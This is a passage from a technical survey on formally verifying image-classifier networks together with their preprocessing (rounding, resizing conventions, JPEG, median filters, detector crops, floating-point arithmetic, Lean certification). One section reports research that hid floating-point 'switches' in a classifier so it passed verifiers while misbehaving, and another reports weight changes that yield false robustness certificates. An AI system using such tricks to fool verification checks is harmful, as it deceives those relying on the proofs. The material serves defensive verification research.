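Leaving out the rounding can make a proof unsound. If two raw pixels of 100 and 103 have resize weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the new pixel is 100.75, which rounds to 101. When both raw pixels can change by up to 8, the unrounded value can reach 108.75, which the software rounds to 109. A box around the unrounded values therefore misses an input that the network can receive. A box of ±8 around the rounded value, from 93 to 109, is exact for this pixel.

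### Integer variables

The exact alternative is to declare the rounded value y as a whole number in an optimization problem. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, do this for networks that round after every layer so that they can run on cheap integer arithmetic. They use two inequalities:

y − x ≤ 0.5
x − y ≤ 0.5 − ε.

The small number ε stands in for a strict inequality, which the solver doesn't support. With a suitable ε, exactly one whole number satisfies both inequalities, so the method is sound and complete.

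Their tool, EQV, first computes bounds that are quick to compute and searches for counterexamples, then calls the integer solver only for what these steps leave unresolved. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images each version failed to settle within 300 seconds. The radius is the largest permitted change to a pixel.

| Network | Radius | Integer solver alone | With bounds | EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
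| Two layers of 256 neurons | 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| | 8 | 99 | 62 | 55 |
| Two layers of 512 neurons | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| | 8 | 100 | 89 | 87 |
| Small convolutional | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| | 8 | 84 | 5 | 4 |

The bounds help because they are enough to decide some images and they narrow the ranges of the integer variables for the rest. More time helps less than the bounds do. With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved 88 percent of the images robust for the 512-neuron network at radius 4, but only 16 percent at radius 8, where it left 82 percent undecided.

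Preprocessing rounds each pixel value once, not at every layer, so it may be easier to verify. It still adds an integer variable for every pixel value, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 color image.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying networks with rounding is PSPACE-hard. Verifying ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. But the proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits. With 8-bit pixels, running the network is a quick way to check a counterexample, so the theorem doesn't explain the timeouts. A more relevant observation in the same paper is that a rounded function has many flat pieces, up to 256 for an 8-bit value, whereas a ReLU has only two pieces. Linear programming works well for ReLUs but is very inefficient for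 functions with many steps.

Some tools support these steps, but users have to do some of the work. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) lists rounding, clipping, signs, maxima and either-or conditions among the constraints that its bound computation, case splitting and integer solver all support. For signs, maxima and either-or conditions, it can also produce a proof that a separate program can check, but it can't yet do this for rounding or clipping. PyTorch doesn't save quantized models in the standard ONNX format, so users have to add these constraints through Marabou's Python interface. In auto_LiRPA, a user can supply the two lines as the bounding rule of a custom operator.

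### When a program can try every case

Eight-bit raw inputs have only finitely many values, so in principle a program could run the network on all of them instead of computing bounds. This is practical when a single number determines how the whole image changes. According to *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, the 511 brightness shifts from −255 to 255 cover every possible result, and at most 65,536 factors are enough for contrast.

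Enumerating every altered image fails when pixels vary independently. With a budget of 8 steps, each pixel has up to 17 possible values, so a 784-pixel MNIST digit has up to 17^784, or about 10^965, altered versions. Even if only 20 pixels can change, each by at most one step up or down, there are 3.5 billion versions.

Enumeration suits nearest-neighbor sampling particularly well. This method copies the closest old pixel instead of averaging four, so a rotation only remaps pixel positions, as *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) describes. In the earlier example of a dark picture with a bright line in row 4, the pixel at (12, 5) now stays at 0.2 until about 2.37 degrees, when its source point becomes closer to row 4 than to row 5. The pixel then jumps to the line's value of 0.8 and keeps that value until about 7 degrees. Any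 slice of angles that includes the jump has interval bounds of [0.2, 0.8], however narrow the slice.

Cutting the range exactly at the jump removes the error for this pixel, but other pixels jump at other angles. VeriVis, the tool from the same 2017 paper, collects the jump angles of all the pixels. Between two neighboring jumps the picture doesn't change, so one run of the network covers every angle in between. For a 299 by 299 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, at most 95,496 runs are enough. (The printed formula for the jump angles pairs the coordinates wrongly. For a point that turns by 30 degrees, it gives 64.)

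VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it can check ImageNet classifiers, driving models and commercial image-recognition services. Across fifteen systems and twelve kinds of change, it verified 31.7 percent of the test images on average and found violations in every system.

Fischer and colleagues point out that this approach becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation. In the example, the bilinear pixel brightens by about 33 of the 255 steps per degree. If the software rounds its value, the pixel jumps about 33 times per degree, while the nearest-neighbor pixel jumps at most once. Without rounding, only floating-point precision limits the number of different pictures.

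### Thresholds

Some systems turn a gray image into black and white by comparing each pixel value x with a threshold t. The output is known exactly if x can't cross t. Otherwise it may be 0 or 1, so its bounds give no information. If x lies between t − 8 and t + 8, linear inequalities can add a little information by requiring the output to be at least (x − t)/8 and at most 1 + (x − t)/8. Pixels far above the threshold are then probably white, but at x = t the inequalities still allow everything from 0 to 1.

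Methods for networks with binary neurons also apply to thresholds in preprocessing. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) added support for sign functions to Marabou, using a trapezoid-shaped enclosure of this kind and a search that splits on each sign. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) strengthens the integer program with extra inequalities derived from the network's layers. Alberti and colleagues note that ONNX's Sign operator returns 0 when its input is 0, so a threshold built from it has a third output value when a pixel exactly equals the threshold. With whole-number pixels, comparing against 127.5 instead of 128 avoids this.

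### JPEG compression

JPEG compression is almost entirely linear. *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification* (2023) describes how the encoder converts red, green and blue to brightness and color channels, and turns each 8-by-8 block of values into 64 frequency coefficients. The encoder then divides each coefficient F by a step size Q from a table and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by Q and reverses the other linear steps, then rounds and clips the pixel values.

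Rounding changes a coefficient by at most Q/2, so a sound bound is easy to write down. Each pixel is a weighted sum of all 64 coefficients, however, so their errors can add up. If Q is 16 for every coefficient, each can be off by up to 8. The absolute values of the weights for any one pixel sum to 6.98, so the pixel can be off by up to about 56 brightness steps, seven times a raw budget of 8.

Much of this variation is real. In a uniform mid-gray block, a single pixel that is 33 steps too bright contributes at most 7.94 to any coefficient, so all 64 contributions round to zero and the bright pixel disappears. At 34 steps, some contributions no longer round to zero.

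Interval bounds are sometimes much tighter, because coarse rounding also removes variation. If the highest-frequency coefficient starts at 0 and has a step size of 99, changing every pixel by up to 7 levels moves it by at most 46, so it always rounds to 0. An interval verifier can prove this.

No published work seems to verify a network preceded by JPEG compression. The closest result is *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which propagates bounds through a neural decoder that reconstructs transmitted images and certifies a limit on the average pixel error. The decoder consists of network layers, so it doesn't contain JPEG's table of rounded coefficients.

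People who train networks together with JPEG avoid the jumps by replacing the rounding step. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) describes versions that use a cubic polynomial approximation or a smooth, probabilistic quantizer instead. These substitutes are safe to use when searching for counterexamples, because a program can check each candidate with real rounding. A proof that uses them is unsound unless the verifier also includes a bound on the approximation error.

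A simpler option is to treat the compressed file as the raw input. Encoding then happens before the verified function begins, and decoding is linear except for the final rounding and clipping. But the proof covers only changes to the stored coefficients, not to the scene or the camera's original pixels.

### Medians and other steps that depend on order

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, which removes isolated specks. It involves sorting but has no jumps: if every input changes by at most 8, so does the median. For three values,

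median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)).

Take raw values of 100, 110 and 180, each of which can change by up to 8. Interval bounds give:

- min(a, b) in [92, 108];
- max(a, b) in [102, 118];
- min(max(a, b), c) in [102, 118];
- the median in [102, 118].

ReLUs can express a maximum, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), but interval bounds on this formula lose precision. If a and b both lie in [92, 108], the exact range of their maximum is also [92, 108], but the formula gives an upper bound of 124. A verifier that supports maxima directly, such as Marabou, avoids this problem.

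Exact bounds on each median still don't capture the fact that neighboring medians share pixels. A full encoding does, but it is large. A standard method finds the median of a 3 by 3 window with 19 comparisons, each needing one ReLU, so a 224 by 224 color image needs about 2.9 million ReLUs. Many comparisons have a fixed result because the two pixel ranges don't overlap. The hard ones are in smooth regions, where neighboring pixels differ by less than the perturbation budget allows them to change. If only the overall brightness varies, the brightness shift cancels in every comparison, and linear bounds show that the order never changes.

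Brückner and Lomuscio handle blur and sharpening filters by adding a linear layer in front of the network, but this doesn't work for median filters, which aren't linear. VeriVis handles both median filters and blurs by trying every window size on a fixed image.

Automatic contrast stretches an image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 255. Some versions use percentiles instead, to ignore a few extreme pixels. A percentile is easy to bound, because the kth smallest pixel value lies between the kth smallest of the pixels' lower limits and the kth smallest of their upper limits, and it can reach both. Encoding the sort exactly is much harder, because a standard sorting network for a 256 by 256 image uses about 4 million comparisons.

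The stretching can cause more trouble than the sorting. If the pixels of a foggy image range from 100 to 120 and each can change by up to 8, the difference between the darkest and brightest pixels can be anywhere from 4 to 36. A pixel of 110 can become the darkest in the image or the brightest, so its stretched value can be anything from 0 to 255. As with standardizing a nearly uniform image, a better bounding method can't narrow this range, because the pixel can actually reach both extremes.

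Histogram equalization depends on the order of pixel values, and its output can jump when that order changes. In its simplest form, a pixel's new value is 255 times the share of pixels that are no brighter than it. Four pixels with values 100, 101, 102 and 200 become 64, 128, 191 and 255 after rounding. Raising the first pixel from 100 to 103 makes it brighter than the next two, so its new value jumps from 64 to 191.

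A program can find the exact range of a single pixel's equalized value by counting how many other pixels must be no brighter and how many could be. If an image uses all brightness levels equally, a raw budget of 8 steps moves a midtone by about 16 steps after equalization. If all its pixels lie within 16 steps of each other, any pixel can end up almost anywhere in the output range. Encoding every comparison exactly is infeasible for large images, since 65,536 pixels form about 2 billion pairs.

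### Crops chosen by a detector

Many systems use one network to find an object and another to classify a crop around it. A verification query on the raw input then covers both networks and the code between them. In a common type of detector described in *Soft-NMS* (2017), this code ranks the candidate boxes by score and keeps about the top 6,000. Non-maximum suppression then repeatedly takes the best remaining box and discards those that overlap it by more than a set threshold. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this reduces thousands of candidates to hundreds.

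As long as the same box is selected, its edges move only slightly, and the crop behaves like a small translation and scaling. But methods for verifying networks under these changes mostly assume a fixed original image. Here the raw pixels vary too, so the interpolation multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain pixel values.

Cropping is harder to verify when the permitted changes can alter which object scores highest. Suppose a road sign scores 0.81 and a billboard 0.80, and the changes can move each score by 0.02. The classifier may then receive either crop. Bounding each pixel over both crops would also admit every blend of sign and billboard. Case splitting avoids this by verifying the sign's crop under the condition that the sign scores higher, and the billboard's crop under the opposite condition. Marabou can express this choice with its either-or constraints.

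The number of cases depends on how the system uses the crops. If ten objects have three possible boxes each and the classifier handles every crop separately, 30 cases are enough. But if a later network receives all ten crops together, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Suppression adds another difficulty because the number of crops can change when an overlap crosses the threshold, and verifiers generally expect arrays of fixed size.

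Published work covers parts of this chain. *VerifIoU* (2024) certifies the box that a detector draws around a runway, measuring its overlap with the true box by intersection over union (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). An example shows why the method of bounding matters. Let the true box be 10 by 10, and let each edge of the predicted box be off by up to 1 in either direction:

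- Bounding the intersection, the areas, the union and the quotient one after another gives an overlap between 0.36 and 1.56, although it can never exceed 1.
- Dividing the smallest possible intersection, 64, by the largest possible union, 144, gives a lower bound of 0.44. The camera-and-LiDAR study *COMMIT*, by Huang and colleagues, uses this kind of quotient for three-dimensional boxes.
- Bounding the overlap as a single function gives the true range, 0.64 to 1.

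If the overlap must be at least 0.5, only the last calculation proves that it is. *VerifIoU* compares step-by-step bounds with bounds on the whole function and finds that bounding the whole function works better overall. It leaves non-maximum suppression to future work. No published proof appears to cover a detector, its crop and a classifier together.

An engineer could instead split the problem into two proofs. One would show that the detector's box always stays within a certain range, and the other that the classifier is right for every crop in that range. Together they would establish the property for raw inputs, but they would also have to cover combinations of pixel changes and box positions that never occur.

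Decisions with few outcomes are easier to split into separate queries. A photo file can specify one of eight orientations, so covering them all takes eight queries. But a service that accepts every image size from 100 by 100 to 4,000 by 4,000 pixels needs about 15 million resize matrices, one for each combination of width and height.

### Random and unspecified steps

If preprocessing uses random numbers, a verifier can treat them as extra inputs and require the property to hold for every draw. A random 224 by 224 crop from a 256 by 256 image has 1,089 possible positions, so a program can try them all for a fixed image. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the property usually fails for some draw, and a statistical guarantee is more suitable. A proof for every draw is also stronger than necessary if the system is allowed to fail occasionally.

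Another problem is that a step's description can allow more than one result. Rounding 2.5 to the nearest whole number can give 2 or 3. EQV's inequalities give 3, while PyTorch's rounding function gives 2 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number. Ties may be rare inside a network with irregular weights, but they are common in preprocessing. When software halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four whole-number pixels, about a quarter of the averages end in exactly one half.

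Nearest-neighbor resizing has the same ambiguity in its coordinates. *Extend RESIZE's NEAREST rounding modes*, a forum post about the hardware specification TOSA, notes that ONNX offers four rounding modes and TOSA only one. Three of the four occur in actual models. Even when the mode is specified, an implementation can deviate from it. *Fix round_prefer_ceil nearest mode for negative halfway values in Resize op* corrects an error in onnxruntime, a widely used program for running ONNX models, that rounded a coordinate of −0.5 to −1 instead of 0. Jenn's 2026 conference talk *SONNX* discusses such limits of ONNX for safety certification and a working group that is preparing a stricter version.

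When a step's exact behavior is uncertain, a verifier can often allow every plausible result. For rounding ties, it can drop ε from EQV's second inequality, so that 2.5 may become either 2 or 3. The proof then holds under any tie rule, but the looser encoding allows a few false counterexamples. The same approach works for the four resize modes.

Checking every possibility doesn't work when nobody can list them, as with a camera chip that sharpens and denoises pictures by an undocumented method. The only sound bound on the chip's output is the trivial one, that each pixel value lies between 0 and 255. The practical choice is to define the raw input as the chip's output, which leaves the chip outside the proof.

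## Whether the proof covers the system that runs

Choosing a raw input, such as the camera chip's output, fixes where a proof begins. Whether the proof then holds for the running system depends on four premises:

- The preprocessing in the verified graph computes the same function as the code that runs.
- The verifier's bounds allow for the arithmetic of the deployed hardware.
- Each change, such as noise or a rotation, enters the verified computation where it enters the real one.
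- The set R contains the inputs that the owner of the system is concerned about.

If all four hold, a proof that f(p(r)) satisfies Q for every r in R also applies to the system. Verifiers normally assume all four without checking them.

### Half a pixel

Resizing shows how easily the verified function and the running one can differ. The program has to decide which point of the old image corresponds to pixel x of the new one, counting from zero. ONNX's *Resize*, the specification of the standard resizing operator, offers several formulas. If s is the old width divided by the new width, three of them are:

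- `half_pixel`: (x + 0.5) · s − 0.5
- `asymmetric`: x · s
- `align_corners`: x · (old width − 1) / (new width − 1)

The first treats a pixel as a small square whose center lies half a pixel from its edge. The second lines up the centers of the first pixels, and the third lines up the centers of both the first and the last. The earlier example of three pixels shrinking to two used `half_pixel`. For raw values of 100, 150 and 200, bilinear interpolation gives:

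| Convention | Positions in the old row | New pixels |
|---|---|---|
| `half_pixel` | 0.25 and 1.75 | 112.5 and 187.5 |
| `asymmetric` | 0 and 1.5 | 100 and 175 |
| `align_corners` | 0 and 2 | 100 and 200 |

Suppose the verified graph uses `half_pixel` and each raw value can change by up to 8. The first new pixel then ranges from 104.5 to 120.5. If the deployed code uses `asymmetric`, that pixel is 100 for the unaltered picture, so the proof doesn't cover even that picture.

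In a larger image, the mismatch between these two conventions shifts the resized image. Resizing from 640 pixels to 256 produces a shift of 0.75 raw pixels, or 0.3 pixels of the network's input, along each axis. This is larger than the quarter-pixel translations in one of the MNIST tests described earlier.

Differing defaults make this mistake easy. Huawei's documentation of ONNX operators gives `half_pixel` as the default from version 11 of the operator set and lists no such setting for version 10. NVIDIA's documentation gives `asymmetric` as the default for its resizing layer. An engineer who rebuilds a graph by hand and keeps both defaults therefore gets two different functions.

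Rotations also need a convention for the image's center. If the pixels of a 28 by 28 image have coordinates from 0 to 27, the center is at 13.5 on each axis. A program that rotates the image by 30 degrees about 14 instead shifts every source point by 0.37 pixels. Durand and colleagues added half-pixel corrections when they re-implemented Batten and colleagues' method.

### Deploying the graph or comparing two programs

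Deploying the combined graph is the most direct way to make the two functions equal. It also resolves the earlier objection to merged files and leaves engineers with only one description of the preprocessing to maintain.

Different programs can produce different outputs from the same graph. According to a code change for onnxruntime listed on SemanticDiff, a converter for Qualcomm's QNN software ignored the rounding mode of nearest-neighbor resizing, so its result was accurate only for rounding down. If two pixels a and b become three under the `asymmetric` convention, the source positions are 0, 0.67 and 1.33. Rounding down gives a, a, b, while rounding to the nearest gives a, b, b.

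The meaning of a graph also depends on its ONNX version. Roy and colleagues recommend recording that version for every verification task. VNN-LIB 2.0 currently requires a solver to stop with an error if a query combines model files from different ONNX versions. An engineer who puts preprocessing in a separate file, as in the earlier `prep` example, therefore has to export it with the same version as the network.

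The alternative is to keep the preprocessing code separate and show that it agrees with the graph. Testing both on random noise will almost certainly expose a difference in resizing convention, whereas a uniform gray image gives the same result under all three conventions. If both programs are known to be affine, a finite set of tests can prove that they agree. A black image and one image for each raw value, with only that value switched on, together determine every constant and every weight. The three-pixel row needs four tests. This proof fails if the code rounds to whole brightness steps, because the code is then no longer affine.

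Proving that two pieces of general code agree is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that software verifiers couldn't prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for arrays larger than 10 by 10 by 10. But it would be enough to prove that the two programs never differ by more than δ in any network input. The verifier can then add independent noise of size δ after the preprocessing, and the resulting proof covers both programs.

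### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers prove facts about exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives the correct answer, 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the answer is 0. Interval bounds computed in the first order are [512, 512], so they exclude the 0 produced by a machine that uses the second order.

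Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used sums like this in *No Soundness in the Real World* to hide switches in a digit classifier. With a switch off, the network classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly, and with it on, 0.11 percent. One version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had the low accuracy when it processed images one at a time and the high accuracy when it processed them in batches of ten.

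They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks. All ten detected the easiest ordering switch but missed the hardest one and the switch that responds to numerical precision. The hardest ordering switch stayed off in all eight environments they tried, though other environments could turn it on. They also prove when interval bounds are safe. The deployed program must add in a fixed, known order, and the verifier must use the same order, precision and rounding. Parallel hardware often doesn't add in a fixed order.

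These attacks require control over the network's weights. The danger is much smaller for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic. The search found some for naturally trained networks, but only at ℓ₂ radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, it found none among the test images.

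Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, adjacent numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so the small differences that decide the class are lost to rounding. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 percent. The real-arithmetic certifier gives good answers for ordinary networks because their rounding errors are small, but it doesn't check the size of those errors.

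Preprocessing can also magnify a rounding error. If resizing gives 100.4999999 on one machine and 100.5000001 on another, and the software then rounds to whole numbers, the network receives 100 on the first and 101 on the second, a difference of one full brightness step. Folding normalization into a layer also changes the order of operations and rounds the new weights, so the folded graph's outputs can differ slightly from the original code's even though the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic.

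### Three replies to the rounding problem

The `real` type of VNN-LIB 2.0, used in the earlier `prep` example, makes the assumption explicit. Choosing `real` instead of `float32` permits an analysis that may be wrong for the floating-point program. The type indicates what kind of proof to expect, but it doesn't make the proof any stronger.

Another approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues translated networks into C and gave them to eight software verifiers, which model every rounding step. This can catch errors that proofs in real arithmetic miss. For instance, the activation function x / (|x| + 1) should never decrease, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Conversely, for 2 of 208 properties that neural network verifiers had refuted, none of the reported counterexamples worked in the C version.

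Preprocessing fits easily into this approach because it is usually ordinary code, but the tools aren't ready. On 912 test programs, with 15 minutes for each, the average verifier gave the right answer for 11 percent and a wrong one for 3 percent. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. On average, the tools solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers but only 3 percent of those about small control networks from the verification competition. The proof also applies only to the C program, which fixes one order of operations where ONNX leaves the order open.

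Murray's own certifier keeps the real-number analysis and adds a margin for rounding. Let m be the gap between the winning score and another score, and L a Lipschitz constant for that gap. A real-arithmetic certifier approves an image for changes of up to ε if m > Lε. Murray requires

m > Lε + E,

where E bounds the rounding error at the image itself plus the largest rounding error at any input within ε of it. A separate bound is necessary because no Lipschitz constant describes the rounded network: its output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision to measure how large the rounding errors and internal values really were.

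| Dataset | ε | Real arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network, since a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. The bound on rounding errors grows with the size of the input, while the term Lε grows with the permitted change, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with that change.

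The theory covers networks of fully connected layers, with or without ReLUs, so it could include an affine preprocessing step as another layer. It doesn't cover convolutions or rotations as such. A proof in Rocq supports the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified. The theory assumes that the machine keeps extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow replaces them, so Murray ran the networks in another library and worked out by hand a version for TensorFlow's behavior.

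### Rotating before or after resizing

When a camera tilts, the full-size picture rotates before the software shrinks it. Shrinking the picture first gives a different result, but most certificates cover that order because researchers rotate dataset images that are already small.

A black 4 by 4 picture has one white pixel, of value 255, in its upper right quarter. The software averages blocks of pixels to shrink the picture to 2 by 2. The table compares two positions for the white pixel under a 45-degree counterclockwise rotation with bilinear interpolation and black filling. It shows only the top row because the bottom row is black in every case.

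| White pixel | Resized only | Resized, then rotated | Rotated, then resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the center | 0, 64 | 25, 25 | 30, 30 |
| In the corner | 0, 64 | 25, 25 | 12, 12 |

Both raw pictures shrink to the same small picture, so rotating after resizing gives the same result for both, whatever the angle or interpolation method. Rotating first gives different results because the corner pixel moves partly out of view. In the second row, the error is 13 brightness steps.

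DeepG, Super-DeepG, FGV and the piecewise-linear method all rotate MNIST or CIFAR-10 images at the size the network receives, so their proofs are about rotated small images. Durand and colleagues state their limits in physical units, but they too apply the camera movement to the dataset image and pass the pixel bounds straight to the verifier. For the runway classifier, this amounts to modeling a camera with 32 by 32 pixels. The camera-smoothing study by Hu and colleagues and the *Abstract Rendering* method instead render each view from a three-dimensional scene, so they apply the movement before the image is formed.

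Existing methods could handle the right order, with rotation before resizing. A verifier could compute linear bounds for each rotated raw pixel and then apply the resizing weights to those bounds, and the results would still be sound. The main difficulty is the number of pixels. Shrinking a 640 by 640 image to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks requires bounds for all 409,600 raw pixels in each channel, compared with 1,024 for the resized image. Bilinear resizing reads at most four raw pixels for each output pixel, so bounds for 4,096 would be enough.

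Starting from the full camera frame can also solve the problem of missing edges. If the system crops the frame before resizing it, a rotation brings real pixels from outside the crop into view, so the verifier doesn't have to fill in made-up values.

### Which inputs the proof covers

A proof over R doesn't cover inputs outside R, even if it models the computation perfectly. For ACAS Xu, R can be a range of distances, angles and speeds that an aviation expert understands, and one proof covers every encounter within it. The running system can check whether the current measurements are in R with a few comparisons.

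Nobody can write down such a set for all photographs of stop signs. Image certificates therefore start from individual test pictures, and a proof about one of them doesn't cover the next photograph. The certified accuracy only estimates how often similar proofs would succeed for new pictures. When Super-DeepG proves 65 of 100 images robust, the true share for images of the same kind could reasonably lie between 55 and 74 percent, if the hundred are a random sample. That estimate may not hold for pictures taken in rain or with a new camera.

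More test inputs make the estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate. Murray certified the HIGGS classifier on all 500,000 of its test inputs, and the result still covers only small neighborhoods around those inputs. Their radius of 0.1 applies to the standardized inputs, so in raw units it differs from one measurement to the next.

A fast certifier can get around the problem by checking each input when it arrives. Murray's takes a few milliseconds, so a system has time to switch to a safe action if the check fails. But a successful check shows only that nearby inputs get the same class, and that class may be wrong. For rotations, the limit that Fischer and colleagues pointed out also applies, because the system doesn't have the original picture.

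### One definition for running and proving

In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to remove the gap between the program that runs and the one a verifier analyzes. They list preprocessing mismatches and padding conventions among the ordinary bugs that can produce a valid certificate for the wrong computation. In their system, an engineer writes the network in the proof assistant Lean, in a style similar to PyTorch. Lean translates it into a graph with an exact mathematical meaning, and the same graph is used to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates.

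The graph's numbers can be real numbers, intervals, linear bounds or a bit-by-bit model of single precision. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can search for a proof, but Lean checks the certificate against the graph, so an error in the search can't by itself produce a false theorem. If the engineer also writes the preprocessing in Lean and the deployed system runs that version, both steps have one definition. The engineer still has to choose where a rotation enters and which inputs belong to R.

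The experiments are small. Lean certified 318 of 360 test images of 8-by-8-pixel digits for a classifier with a single linear layer. On 30 problems with larger digit networks, Lean's own bounds proved 6. An outside program found bounds for 13, but Lean would still have to check them. Modeling single-precision arithmetic exactly is also slow. One step in the design of a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean's bit-by-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

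The proofs don't cover several parts of the system. They rely on the correctness of Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. The kernel can't reason about Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, which the digit-network experiment used to recompute the bounds. It also doesn't check code for graphics processors, and George and colleagues treat that code's agreement with the formal definition as an assumption to test. For existing models, a Python program converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files before Lean reads them. If that program misreads a resizing convention, Lean will still check the proof correctly, but the proof will be about the wrong graph.
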